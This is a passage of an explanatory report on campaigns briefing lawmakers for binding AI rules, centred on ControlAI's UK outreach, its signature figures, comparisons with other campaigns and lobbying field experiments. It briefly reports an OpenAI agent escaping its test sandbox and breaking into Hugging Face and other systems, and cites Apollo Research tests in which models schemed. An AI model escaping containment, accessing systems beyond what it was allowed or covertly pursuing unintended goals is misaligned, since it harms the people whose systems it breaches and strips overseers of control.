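# Briefing legislators to win binding rules and treaties on advanced AI

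## What a legislative briefing is and what makes a rule binding

A legislative briefing is a meeting in which an organisation explains an issue to a lawmaker or the lawmaker's staff, usually ending with a request. Charities and campaign groups have used briefings for decades on subjects such as climate and foreign aid. In the past few years, a small number of organisations have begun using them to press for laws on advanced artificial intelligence. They focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and often on superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual work. They fear that such systems could help people make weapons, attack computer networks or escape human control, and that competing companies will not show restraint unless the law requires it. Opponents reply that strict rules would severely damage a valuable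 industry and that campaigners exaggerate the danger.

A briefing ends with a request, which campaigners call "the ask". It may be to sign a campaign statement (a short published text that lawmakers support by name), table an amendment or sponsor a bill. A member of parliament can sign a statement alone in a minute, but a bill needs a majority and usually a government willing to give it time. Much of the difficulty in judging these campaigns is that a signature may not lead to a law, and a law may not change what AI companies do.

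### Who briefs lawmakers, and what they ask for

Seven organisations recur in the campaigns:

- ControlAI, a non-profit active in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, wants a global prohibition on developing superintelligence, and declines to support measures, such as a moratorium on data centres, that leave that risk in place.
- PauseAI (2024), a volunteer movement, wants a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, under a treaty that every UN member state signs.
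- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that turned to policy work in 2024, wants a global halt to frontier AI development, the aim it restates in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).
- The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, wants a prohibition on superintelligence that stays in force until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support for doing so.
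- Encode, a small advocacy team that began as a youth organisation, wants laws that make frontier developers disclose their safety measures and report serious incidents, and it fights attempts in Congress to block state AI laws.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants tighter control of advanced chips, safeguards against malicious use and protection for whistleblowers, according to the CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities*.
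- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants mandatory tests of advanced models for dangerous capabilities and a permanent legal footing for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In ARI's *Our Priorities* it also opposes federal pre-emption, a US federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, until strong federal rules exist.

A chip registry and a world treaty are such different goals that it makes little sense to judge the campaigns for them by the same measure. Organisations also often ask lawmakers for less than they ultimately want. ControlAI wants a worldwide ban, but the statement it presents to British parliamentarians calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". PauseAI's supporters argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a movement needs "one clear, defensible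 demand". Yet according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, the volunteers PauseAI brought to Washington that year asked congressional offices for three things: to back a pending bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, to speak publicly about the danger of extinction, and to support a treaty under which the United States and China would stop frontier development. An office could back the bill without supporting the treaty.

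### Briefing, lobbying and grassroots pressure

"Briefing" is the campaigners' own word. American law sorts the same meetings into other categories, once for public disclosure and once for tax.

US House of Representatives guidance on lobbying disclosure defines a lobbying contact as any oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about subjects listed in the statute, with some exceptions. Lobbying activities also include planning and background research for such contacts. The same rules apply when an organisation uses its own staff, because the definitions in the US Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act* treat an organisation whose employees lobby for it as both client and employer.

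Tax law limits how much a charity may spend on lobbying, which includes expressing a view to a legislator about specific legislation. Alliance for Justice's *What is lobbying* (2018), a guide for non-profits, warns that a specific proposal can count as legislation before anyone has introduced it or even written it down. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) exempts nonpartisan analysis, discussion of broad social and economic problems, and responses to requests for technical advice. A meeting in which campaigners explain why some researchers fear human extinction could therefore fall outside the definition, but if they end it by asking the legislator to sponsor a particular bill, they have lobbied.

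The two activities mix in practice. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) signed on 15 July lists "awareness" of the risks of transformative AI, including "uncontrolled superintelligence", as a lobbying issue, along with more than a dozen bills. The lobbyists it lists include two former members of Congress. The CAIS Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), a tax status with no such cap on lobbying, but it still describes part of its work as educating policymakers.

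Grassroots pressure works through constituents. The US tax definition in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations) requires a communication to the public that refers to specific legislation, reflects a view on it and encourages people to act. In ordinary use, the term is broader and covers any organised effort to get voters to contact their representatives. ControlAI counts briefings and constituent pressure separately in the United States, reporting more than 100 briefings of members and staff and over 195,000 messages from constituents. PauseAI deliberately mixes the two. At *PauseCon US*, its 2026 gathering in Washington, volunteers trained for meetings with the offices of their own representatives and senators, then demonstrated outside the Capitol. These meetings take the form of briefings, but the volunteers giving them are also voters in the district.

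Britain records less of this. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza notes that the UK register covers consultant lobbyists but not in-house teams, and that MPs do not have to disclose their meetings. Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI, wrote the post and disclose that tie. The main evidence on briefings of British backbenchers is therefore what the campaigns and their allies publish about their own work.

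### Four kinds of rule

A rule is binding when the law sets a duty and a regulator, prosecutor or court can penalise those who break it. Campaigners mostly want binding rules, as statutes or treaties. Voluntary commitments and self-regulation are the alternatives already in use.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, such as California's SB 53, which requires frontier AI companies to be open about their safety measures. A 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis describes how the bill would protect employees who report risks and let the state's attorney general enforce its duties by seeking a civil penalty. At that stage the bill did not specify the size of the penalty, which matters because a fine that a company barely notices would constrain it little more than a promise.

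A legislature can therefore pass a statute without creating a binding rule. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, a survey by the Florida public radio station WLRN, describes two bills from 2026 that differ on this point. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for companies that did not comply. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without a person supervising each step. On this description, companies would face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, even if Congress passed the bill in full.

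A treaty is an agreement between states, so it binds a company only when a government applies it domestically. Under the draft in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories may not develop superintelligence or allow anyone in their jurisdiction to work towards it, and each must create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the agreement's limits on research. If a state cheats, the other signatories could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use military force. A state could leave on twelve months' notice. A treaty is legally binding, but its force depends on what other governments will do to uphold it, and courts are unlikely to punish a company inside a state that defects.

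A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often made to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. No statute requires OpenAI to do so. Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes and enforces its own rules. Its main form in this field is the safety framework, a document in which a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The two overlap when a company promises a government that it will publish a framework, because the promise is a voluntary commitment and the company still writes and applies the framework alone.

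Some companies support binding rules, at least in public. On 9 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out a plan to lobby Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, back some state legislation, write industry-led standards with other laboratories and build global standards, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The Future of Life Institute takes a harder line on the industry's own rules, saying in *White House working group on AI* (2026) that large technology companies "cannot self-regulate" and asking for enforceable measures, including a government review before release.

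### From a meeting to a change in company behaviour

For a briefing to affect what an AI company does, six things have to happen.

1. Access: a lawmaker or a member of staff agrees to meet.
2. Belief: the lawmaker comes to think that the risk is real and that government should act on it.
3. Public support: the lawmaker says so by name, for instance by signing a campaign statement.
4. Agenda: the issue gets legislative time, as a debate, a hearing, an amendment or a bill in committee.
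5. Enactment: the legislature passes a law, or governments ratify a treaty.
6. Compliance: companies do what the law requires.

ControlAI describes its method as a funnel, and lgonza lists its stages as outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. The funnel goes only as far as getting an issue onto the parliamentary agenda. Whether a rule is then enacted and followed depends mainly on people whom this kind of campaign rarely meets, such as party managers, ministers, regulators and company lawyers.

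An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a campaign has a 60 per cent chance of success at each step, provided that it has cleared the step before. Its chance of getting all the way is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.047,

or a little under 5 per cent. Now let every lawmaker accept a meeting, so that access rises to 100 per cent and the rest stays as it was. The chance of the whole goes up to about 8 per cent. A campaign could report a perfect record on meetings and still fail more than nine times in ten.

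The calculation simplifies how real campaigns work. A bill that fails can come back in the next session, and a party leadership can pass a law whose details most of its members have never thought about. A crisis may strengthen belief in the risk, increase public support and move the issue up the agenda all at once, so the steps are not always independent. A campaign with a 5 per cent chance of producing a law may still be worth funding if the law would prevent something bad enough. But the number of briefings or signatures is, by itself, weak evidence that a binding rule will follow.

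### Why a campaign's effect is hard to isolate

The counterfactual effect of a campaign is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose the briefings in the example above raised the chance of belief from 40 to 60 per cent and changed nothing else. Without them, the overall chance of success would have been about 3.1 per cent, so the campaign added roughly 1.6 percentage points. If the law then passed, the campaigners could truthfully say that they had briefed the lawmakers who voted for it, but it would probably have passed without them.

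Nobody can observe what would have happened without the briefings, and several organisations usually try to influence the same lawmakers. In March 2026 British MPs tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment would give ministers emergency powers to shut down AI systems. According to lgonza, the MP Alex Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input. *One year of PauseAI UK* says that the group's work on a parliamentary debate in December 2025 put it in a strong position to work with MPs on amendments to the same bill. Both accounts may be accurate, but they don't show how much credit each group deserves. Andrea writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the organisation's work "led to" hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament, where people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute also testified. SB 53 had three official sponsors, including Encode, backed by a wide coalition.

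Lawmakers also choose whom to meet. Those who accept an invitation to discuss extinction risk are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore it, so a high rate of signatures after meetings may partly reflect who agreed to meet. Even participants can find it hard to tell what a meeting achieved. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes the meetings with congressional staff as hard to evaluate but encouraging on balance.

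Opposing lobbying also makes a campaign's effect harder to judge. lgonza counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between UK ministers and industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Encode's founder, says the lobbyists who oppose regulation have $125m in funding. A campaign facing that much resistance might help just by preventing a weaker law or a repeal, which would leave very little evidence of its effect.

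### The events of 2026

The largest complication is that during 2026 lawmakers had reasons to worry about AI that didn't come from any campaign. Some were uneasy well before the summer. At a congressional subcommittee's roundtable on 16 April, members of both parties voiced anxieties about AI, and the discussion drifted towards existential concerns, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026). By then ControlAI had been briefing congressional offices for most of a year, so the unease may have come partly from the campaigns, the news or constituents.

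An OpenAI agent then breached Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US tech policy roundup* (2026) gives the sequence of events. During a test, the agent, which ran on two OpenAI models, including an advanced internal prototype, escaped its isolated environment and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July and said it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. An opinion piece in Common Dreams recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google themselves later reported further hacking incidents.

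Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission. On 23 July, House members introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a means of shutting their systems down. Bills seldom go from idea to text in two days, so the sponsors had very likely begun drafting before the breach became public. The Stop Rogue AI Act is more clearly linked to the breach. Its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, announced it on 9 September and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the problem. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

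Warnings from inside the industry came next. In the days before 12 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Common Dreams reports that his post got 153 million views in 36 hours. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed.

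Elected leaders were less receptive. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the next day President Donald Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN reports. More than 100 Democrats urged Johnson to cancel the pre-election recess, but he sent members home to campaign for the November elections. Common Dreams expected no serious consideration of the bills until a new Congress sits in January 2027.

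## How ControlAI briefs parliamentarians in the United Kingdom

ControlAI has published a detailed account of how its staff get meetings with British lawmakers, what they tell them in the briefings, and how many lawmakers sign afterwards. Readers can use the published figures to test some of the campaign's claims with simple arithmetic.

ControlAI's briefings follow a two-step strategy set out in its *The Direct Institutional Plan*. Campaigners design policies that would prevent superintelligence, then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a position. The policies include bans on deliberately building superintelligence and on capabilities that could lead to it, such as automated AI research. Developers would need a licence for advanced work and would have to show, before running a system, that it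 would not use forbidden capabilities. ControlAI wants individual countries to adopt these measures first and then press for a treaty.

Between its founding in October 2023 and mid-2024, ControlAI ran three campaigns in quick succession, including one against deepfakes (realistic AI-generated imitations of real people). Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk, according to Miotti, Amadori and Alfour in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They count it as a failure if staff spend time promoting concern about job losses or autonomous weapons, because they think a ban would be costly and politicians who only vaguely dislike AI would settle for something weaker.

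### Cold outreach

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls starting with people who had shown an interest in the subject. This was slow and reached few people, so she began writing to parliamentarians ControlAI had no connection to, and more agreed to meet than she had expected. When they didn't answer, she followed up relentlessly. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. At the end of each meeting, she tries to ask which colleagues might be interested, and asks for an introduction if she can't reach them herself.

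Parliamentarians have practical reasons to accept a briefing. An MP typically employs three to five people, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have no staff. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot. A free briefing lets them ask basic questions that nobody in the office has time to research.

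### The 45-minute briefing

Two ControlAI staff usually attend. They open with the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company chiefs said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. García Martínez says an adviser from a campaign group has little authority to make such a claim herself, so she shows the lawmaker the list of signatories and points out the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The lawmaker then usually wants to know what worries the signatories.

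The explanation that follows avoids jargon and centers on the phrase "AI is grown, not built". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI developer trains a network on large amounts of data, and the network picks up patterns that nobody wrote into it. Engineers who inspect the result learn little about how it works. Companies are also making these systems more autonomous. As evidence that this could go wrong, García Martínez cites tests by Apollo Research in which models schemed, meaning they covertly pursued goals their developers had not intended.

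She then compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers must show that a bridge will bear several times its expected load, and drug companies must complete trials before they can sell a medicine. She argues that if AI is comparably risky, its developers should also have to demonstrate safety first. She acknowledges that critics could reply that existing safety rules are excessive, or that AI is not like a bridge. The second objection is stronger, because engineers know from past collapses how bridges fail, but nobody has ever tested a superintelligence, so it is unclear what a developer would have to demonstrate.

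To show that voters care, the briefers also cite a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 79 per cent of respondents supported creating a UK AI regulator and 87 per cent supported making developers prove their systems safe before release. Some lawmakers object that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that other employees were willing to give up valuable shares to do the same. One parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, so she recommends asking whether boards always prevent harm. She keeps about four-fifths of the pitch the same and uses the rest to try new arguments.

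### The statement and the request to sign

At the end, the briefers ask the lawmaker to support a campaign statement. Supporters endorse three claims:

- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI benefits science, the economy and public services, but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.
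- The UK can have the benefits and limit the risks by keeping its promise to bring in binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

A lawmaker can sign this without believing that extinction is likely. The first claim only reports what other people have said, and the last asks ministers to do something that, in ControlAI's wording, they have already promised. Only the claim about security commits a signatory to a contested view of superintelligence. None of the three mentions a ban, which García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that ControlAI raises later, once parliamentarians know the issue better.

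Miotti and colleagues chose signatures partly because staff can count them, as a sales team counts customers. They say that even a new graduate can be given the number and told to "make it go up", with no danger of fooling themselves about their progress. This seems too optimistic, because the count shows that staff are collecting names, but a backbencher who will fight for a bill counts the same as a peer who will never mention AI again.

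ControlAI has since added a stricter measure. It counts public declarations about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence that lawmakers make in a speech, article or interview after ControlAI has briefed them. Miotti and colleagues put the British total at 21, when the campaign had about 120 supporters. Even if each declaration came from a different supporter, only about one in six supporters had made one. ControlAI also advises on amendments and is looking for an MP to introduce a bill it has drafted.

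Ministers did not change their policy when the campaign passed 100 supporters. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep up.

### What the lead briefer learned

The first MPs and parliamentary staff to see ControlAI's draft statement told García Martínez, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." She sometimes believed them, but she kept the word because the experts she was citing had used it and she didn't want to change their message. She now asks how many people gave a piece of feedback, and wants much more evidence to change a core message than a detail. People have since signed the statement, so the prediction was wrong, but it is unclear whether the word helped because ControlAI has not published a comparison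 with a milder version.

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what they could actually do, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." An MP can press for a better bus service in the constituency but has no obvious way to act alone on superintelligence. García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier in the meeting. She also advises campaigners to decide which parts of a policy are essential and to give way on the rest. For example, a campaigner who thinks either a carbon tax or a carbon trading scheme could work should not lose an ally over the choice.

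She had expected meetings to feel very different from party to party, but the lawmaker's background mattered more than the party. A degree in computer science, a child working in technology or an interest in environmental problems that require international cooperation could change the conversation.

The first few supporters were the hardest to win, because they had no colleagues' names to reassure them. From about 10 to 40 or 50 supporters, the total rose steadily as the team gave more briefings. After that, García Martínez says, each new signature took less effort because supporters introduced colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs, and meetings became easier to arrange.

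The published totals partly support this. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians and one in three had signed, which suggests about 24 supporters. The campaign passed 100 in December 2025, so it had gained roughly 11 a month since May, compared with perhaps four or five a month before. Growth then slowed to about five a month, with about 25 supporters added from December to early May 2026. ControlAI may have already reached the most receptive people, or its staff may have shifted their time towards legislation. The totals also can't show whether lawmakers were persuading each other or responding to the same news, a problem that randomised experiments can address.

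### How many lawmakers have signed

By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 first briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone. About 59 of the briefings, or 42 per cent, were for MPs or their offices, in a House of Commons of 650. Peers accounted for 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22 per cent.

According to lgonza, the campaign had 125 signatories on 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. It had held more than 160 meetings. The list in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* that month broadly matches the total. Without one duplicate entry for an MP, it names 120 people: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 devolved members. They include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

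Later figures suggest slow growth. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), a Fortune article published on 30 July, gave the total as more than 125. In an undated online comment, ControlAI's chief executive, Miotti, claims that more than 130 lawmakers support its "campaigns". The plural may mean that this figure includes other countries.

lgonza says the campaign has reached about 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, which appears to be too high. For 125 people to be 8.9 per cent of the total, there would have to be about 1,400 parliamentarians. The Commons has 650 members, and in early 2026 the three devolved legislatures had 279 between them. Membership of the Lords varies, but 750 to 850 is a reasonable range. All five chambers together therefore had about 1,680 to 1,780 members, and 125 is between 7.0 and 7.4 per cent of that. The higher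 figure probably comes from counting the devolved signatories while dividing by the membership of Westminster alone. At Westminster the share is 6.2 to 6.6 per cent.

Support is most common in the devolved legislatures, where about 11 per cent of members have signed, compared with about 7 per cent of MPs. Devolved members can speak out and influence their parties, but they cannot vote on bills at Westminster. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May 2026, two days after the count of 125, so some of those signatories may no longer hold a seat.

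### What the conversion rate measures

According to lgonza's figures, about 48.5 per cent of the lawmakers ControlAI meets go on to sign. This counts only people who had not supported the campaign before their meeting. It excludes anyone who signed without a meeting, for example by email, or who signed in person before the briefing began.

Those exclusions matter because many signatories may not have been persuaded in a briefing. Even if all 160 meetings were first briefings with lawmakers who had not yet signed, a conversion rate of 48.5 per cent would produce only about 78 of the 125 signatures. Unless many meetings included several lawmakers, the other 47, more than a third of the total, must have come some other way. lgonza attributes only five to ten to emails from constituents. Supporters may have recruited others, which would still be partly a result of the briefings, but a signature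 by email is not evidence that a 45-minute briefing persuades people.

The lawmakers who agreed to meet are also a small part of Parliament. Andrea Miotti writes in his impact report that ControlAI began by cold-contacting all UK lawmakers. If so, fewer than one in ten had accepted a briefing by May 2026. Those open to the idea were probably more likely to accept, so there is little reason to expect half of the rest to sign.

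The rate has risen from one in three in May 2025, possibly because of a better pitch or a longer list of respected names. More meetings may also now come through introductions, which would bring in friendlier lawmakers, or some people briefed in early 2025 may have taken months to decide.

Sources give different start dates for the campaign, which changes the estimate of how fast it gained signatories. García Martínez says the briefings started in September 2024 and, later in the same post, that systematic ones started in November. ControlAI also uses November, while lgonza and the impact report use December. About three staff worked on the British briefings, out of a total team of 9 to 15. Over lgonza's 16 months, 125 signatories works out to 7.8 a month, or about 31 a year per staff member. December to early May is 17 months, however, which lowers the monthly figure to 7.4. Counting from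 September gives 6.3 a month, or 25 a year per staff member. Counting only the estimated 78 signatures that came from meetings gives about 20 a year per staff member, even using the 16-month period.

### Comparison with eight other British campaigns

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns and concludes that it is among the fastest and most efficient. Two of them did not mainly recruit parliamentarians: the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. The table uses lgonza's figures for the other six, with the yearly rates recalculated. Staff means people working on Parliament.

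| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters and period | Staff | Supporters per year | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement | 125 in 16 months | about 3 | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Backed the Climate and Nature Bill | 246 in 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on leaving the EU | 87 in 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
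| The Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 in 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters | 50 in 3 years | 0.5–2 | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a group of Conservative MPs | 130 at its peak, over 15 years | 3–5 | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups on development | 375 in 40 years | 6–8 | 9 | 1–2 |

lgonza says that ControlAI won more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour, a small group that relies on constituents to put pressure on their representatives. The table doesn't establish that. If Zero Hour had one person working on Parliament, it did better than ControlAI, and if it had two, it did worse. Its bill also made a more specific demand than ControlAI's statement, although lgonza rates both asks as "high".

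The comparison also mixes MPs with other lawmakers. The People's Pledge counted only MPs and recruited 87 in a year. ControlAI had about 46 MPs after 16 months, and Zero Hour had 192 after five and a half years, which are both about 35 a year. Among MPs, the only lawmakers who can vote in the Commons, ControlAI therefore gained support much more slowly than the People's Pledge and at about the same rate as Zero Hour.

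The comparison favours ControlAI because it averages the older campaigns over longer periods. Campaigns often slow down once they have recruited the easiest supporters, and they lose some supporters at each election. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. Comparing each campaign's first 16 months would be fairer, but lgonza gives only totals for most of the older ones.

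lgonza's main defence of ControlAI's record is that it started with none of the advantages the others had. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and a sympathetic press, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days of its launch. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, and only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, was known to have signed a statement on extinction from AI. This is a strong point, and it makes 125 names more impressive than the yearly rates suggest. But lgonza goes too far in saying that there was no existing public sentiment to draw on. ControlAI's own polling found large majorities for regulation, and its briefers could begin every meeting with a statement signed by some of the best-known people in the field.

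The post discloses that its authors are members of Torchbearer Community, that some ControlAI staff founded that group, and that ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. Some of the post's figures come from private communication with ControlAI staff. The post was published for outsiders to criticise, and it lists several limitations, including that signatures are not policy. It still concludes that giving ControlAI more money is likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, although its comparison measures staff and leaves out budgets.

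### Canada and Germany

ControlAI has tried the same method elsewhere with even fewer people. In Canada its only local employee, who had no previous experience in policy, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Miotti and colleagues say that this person held more meetings with representatives in February 2026 than any other lobbyist or advocate in the country. ControlAI's leaders have since testified about extinction risk to committees in both houses of the Canadian Parliament. These results are good evidence that a newcomer can get meetings without contacts. ControlAI also had one employee in Germany in early 2026. The German version of its *Campaign Statement* asks for more than the British one, calling for an international agreement, with verification, to prohibit superintelligence. In April 2026 the German statement listed one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and one sentence still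 said that "Canada" should negotiate the agreement. It is too early to judge the German campaign, and it remains unclear whether lawmakers would sign the British statement as readily if it asked for a ban.

### Criticism of the briefings and their funding

A lawmaker with 45 minutes for AI hears mainly one side. García Martínez advises on how to answer objections, and she states as fact that nobody can develop superintelligence safely or controllably. Miotti and colleagues are more careful in a footnote, where they accept that some experts have ideas for building it safely and claim only that none of those ideas has broad support. A lawmaker deciding whether to back a ban would benefit from hearing that distinction.

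ControlAI answers that parliamentarians already hear plenty from the other side. Several told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. She also tells briefers to be open about how certain they are and to say when a question is outside their expertise. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that ControlAI dominates the debate, but it doesn't fully answer the concern about balance, because a company promoting its products is a poor substitute for an independent researcher who thinks the danger is overstated.

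An online critic has accused ControlAI's leaders of deception and of deliberately blurring extinction risk with other concerns. Miotti replies that he and his colleagues have discussed extinction publicly since 2023, and that the lawmakers on their list support campaigns that mention it explicitly. The complaint may have merit for ControlAI's earlier work, but it fits the British briefings poorly because the statement mentions extinction in its first sentence.

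Less information is public about ControlAI's funding. City AM names Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder, as one of ControlAI's backers. ControlAI is a non-profit in Britain but not a registered charity. It invites individuals considering donations of at least $100,000 to get in touch, and says it isn't set up to take smaller ones. People may question whose views a campaign represents if it depends on a few rich donors, although tens of thousands of citizens have also used ControlAI's tools to write to their lawmakers.

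ControlAI's appeal for $50m a year, which would more than triple its British work, drew more criticism. ControlAI estimated that this budget would give it about a 10 per cent chance of securing an international ban, and that $500m would raise the chance to about 30 per cent. Commenters on the original version, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, objected that a footnote attributed these odds mostly to "gut feeling", and one asked why the higher figure was 30 per cent instead of 3 or 0.3. ControlAI replied that two colleagues had guessed separately and arrived at similar numbers, and it changed the title. Their agreement is weak support for the forecast, because both had helped design the plan. Miotti also says the estimate allows for fiercer lobbying by AI companies, which he expects to grow however much ControlAI raises.

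Another commenter argued that the briefings could make the danger worse, because politicians who learn that AI could be a superweapon might decide to build one, as Elon Musk helped to start OpenAI after hearing warnings about AI. A co-author replied that entrepreneurs and researchers tend to do what they already do for a living, whereas democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution once those people understand the risk. The British campaign gives some reason for the worry. Baroness Berger, one of its leading supporters, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, but also "serious and significant investment in UK sovereign AI capabilities". Those aims are compatible if the investment goes to specialised systems, but a government that provided the money without the guardrails could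 add another competitor to the race that ControlAI wants to stop.

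## What field experiments show about lobbying legislators

Nearly half of the lawmakers that ControlAI briefs later sign its statement, but we can't tell from that figure how many would have signed without a briefing. Political scientists avoid this problem by running field experiments, in which they randomly choose which legislators a lobbyist or campaign approaches.

Suppose a campaign lists 100 legislators and picks 50 at random to brief. The two groups should then be about equally sympathetic, busy and exposed to the news. If 15 of the 50 briefed legislators later back the bill and only 10 of the others do, the best estimate is that the briefings raised support by 10 percentage points. The briefed group may still have included a few more sympathisers by chance, so researchers also report a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if they repeated the draw.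 Here it is about 8.6 points. The plausible range extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 27.

Researchers usually count every legislator they randomly chose to lobby, even those who refused to meet, because leaving those legislators out would bring back the self-selection that random choice removes.

### Briefings on veterans' bills

The trial that most resembles a ControlAI briefing, reported in *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018), took place in 2015 in the lower house of a US state. A staff member of the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators, offered one-on-one briefings to 76 of the house's 99 members. Zelizer randomly chose which four of 16 bills to help veterans each legislator would be briefed on. The staffer explained the problem each bill addressed, its cost and the change it would make to the law, and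 handed over a one-page report. He told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

All 76 legislators agreed to meet. Each received a briefing on four bills but not on the other 12, so Zelizer could compare 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing to 912 without one. He measured cosponsorship, which means publicly adding one's name to a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 per cent of the others, a difference of 5.4 points with a plausible range of about 1 to 10.

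In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer says that talking to 20 legislators won one cosponsor. But each meeting covered four bills, so the 76 meetings produced about 16 extra signatures, or roughly one per five meetings. That is far below ControlAI's conversion rate, though much of the gap may come from lawmakers who would have given ControlAI their signatures anyway.

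The briefings could also reduce support. One bill had a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected only after the briefings. Legislators briefed on the original version were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer singled out this bill after seeing what had happened to it, so this finding is weaker evidence than the main result.

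Briefings had little effect on legislators who rarely backed the sponsor's other bills. Among those with an average record of backing them, a briefing raised the cosponsorship rate from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent, and the increase was larger among the sponsor's regular allies.

Conditions favored the briefer. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, so legislators, who worked part-time with few staff, had no other obvious source of information. Only one of the six bills that reached a vote drew any opposition.

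### Whether support spreads between colleagues

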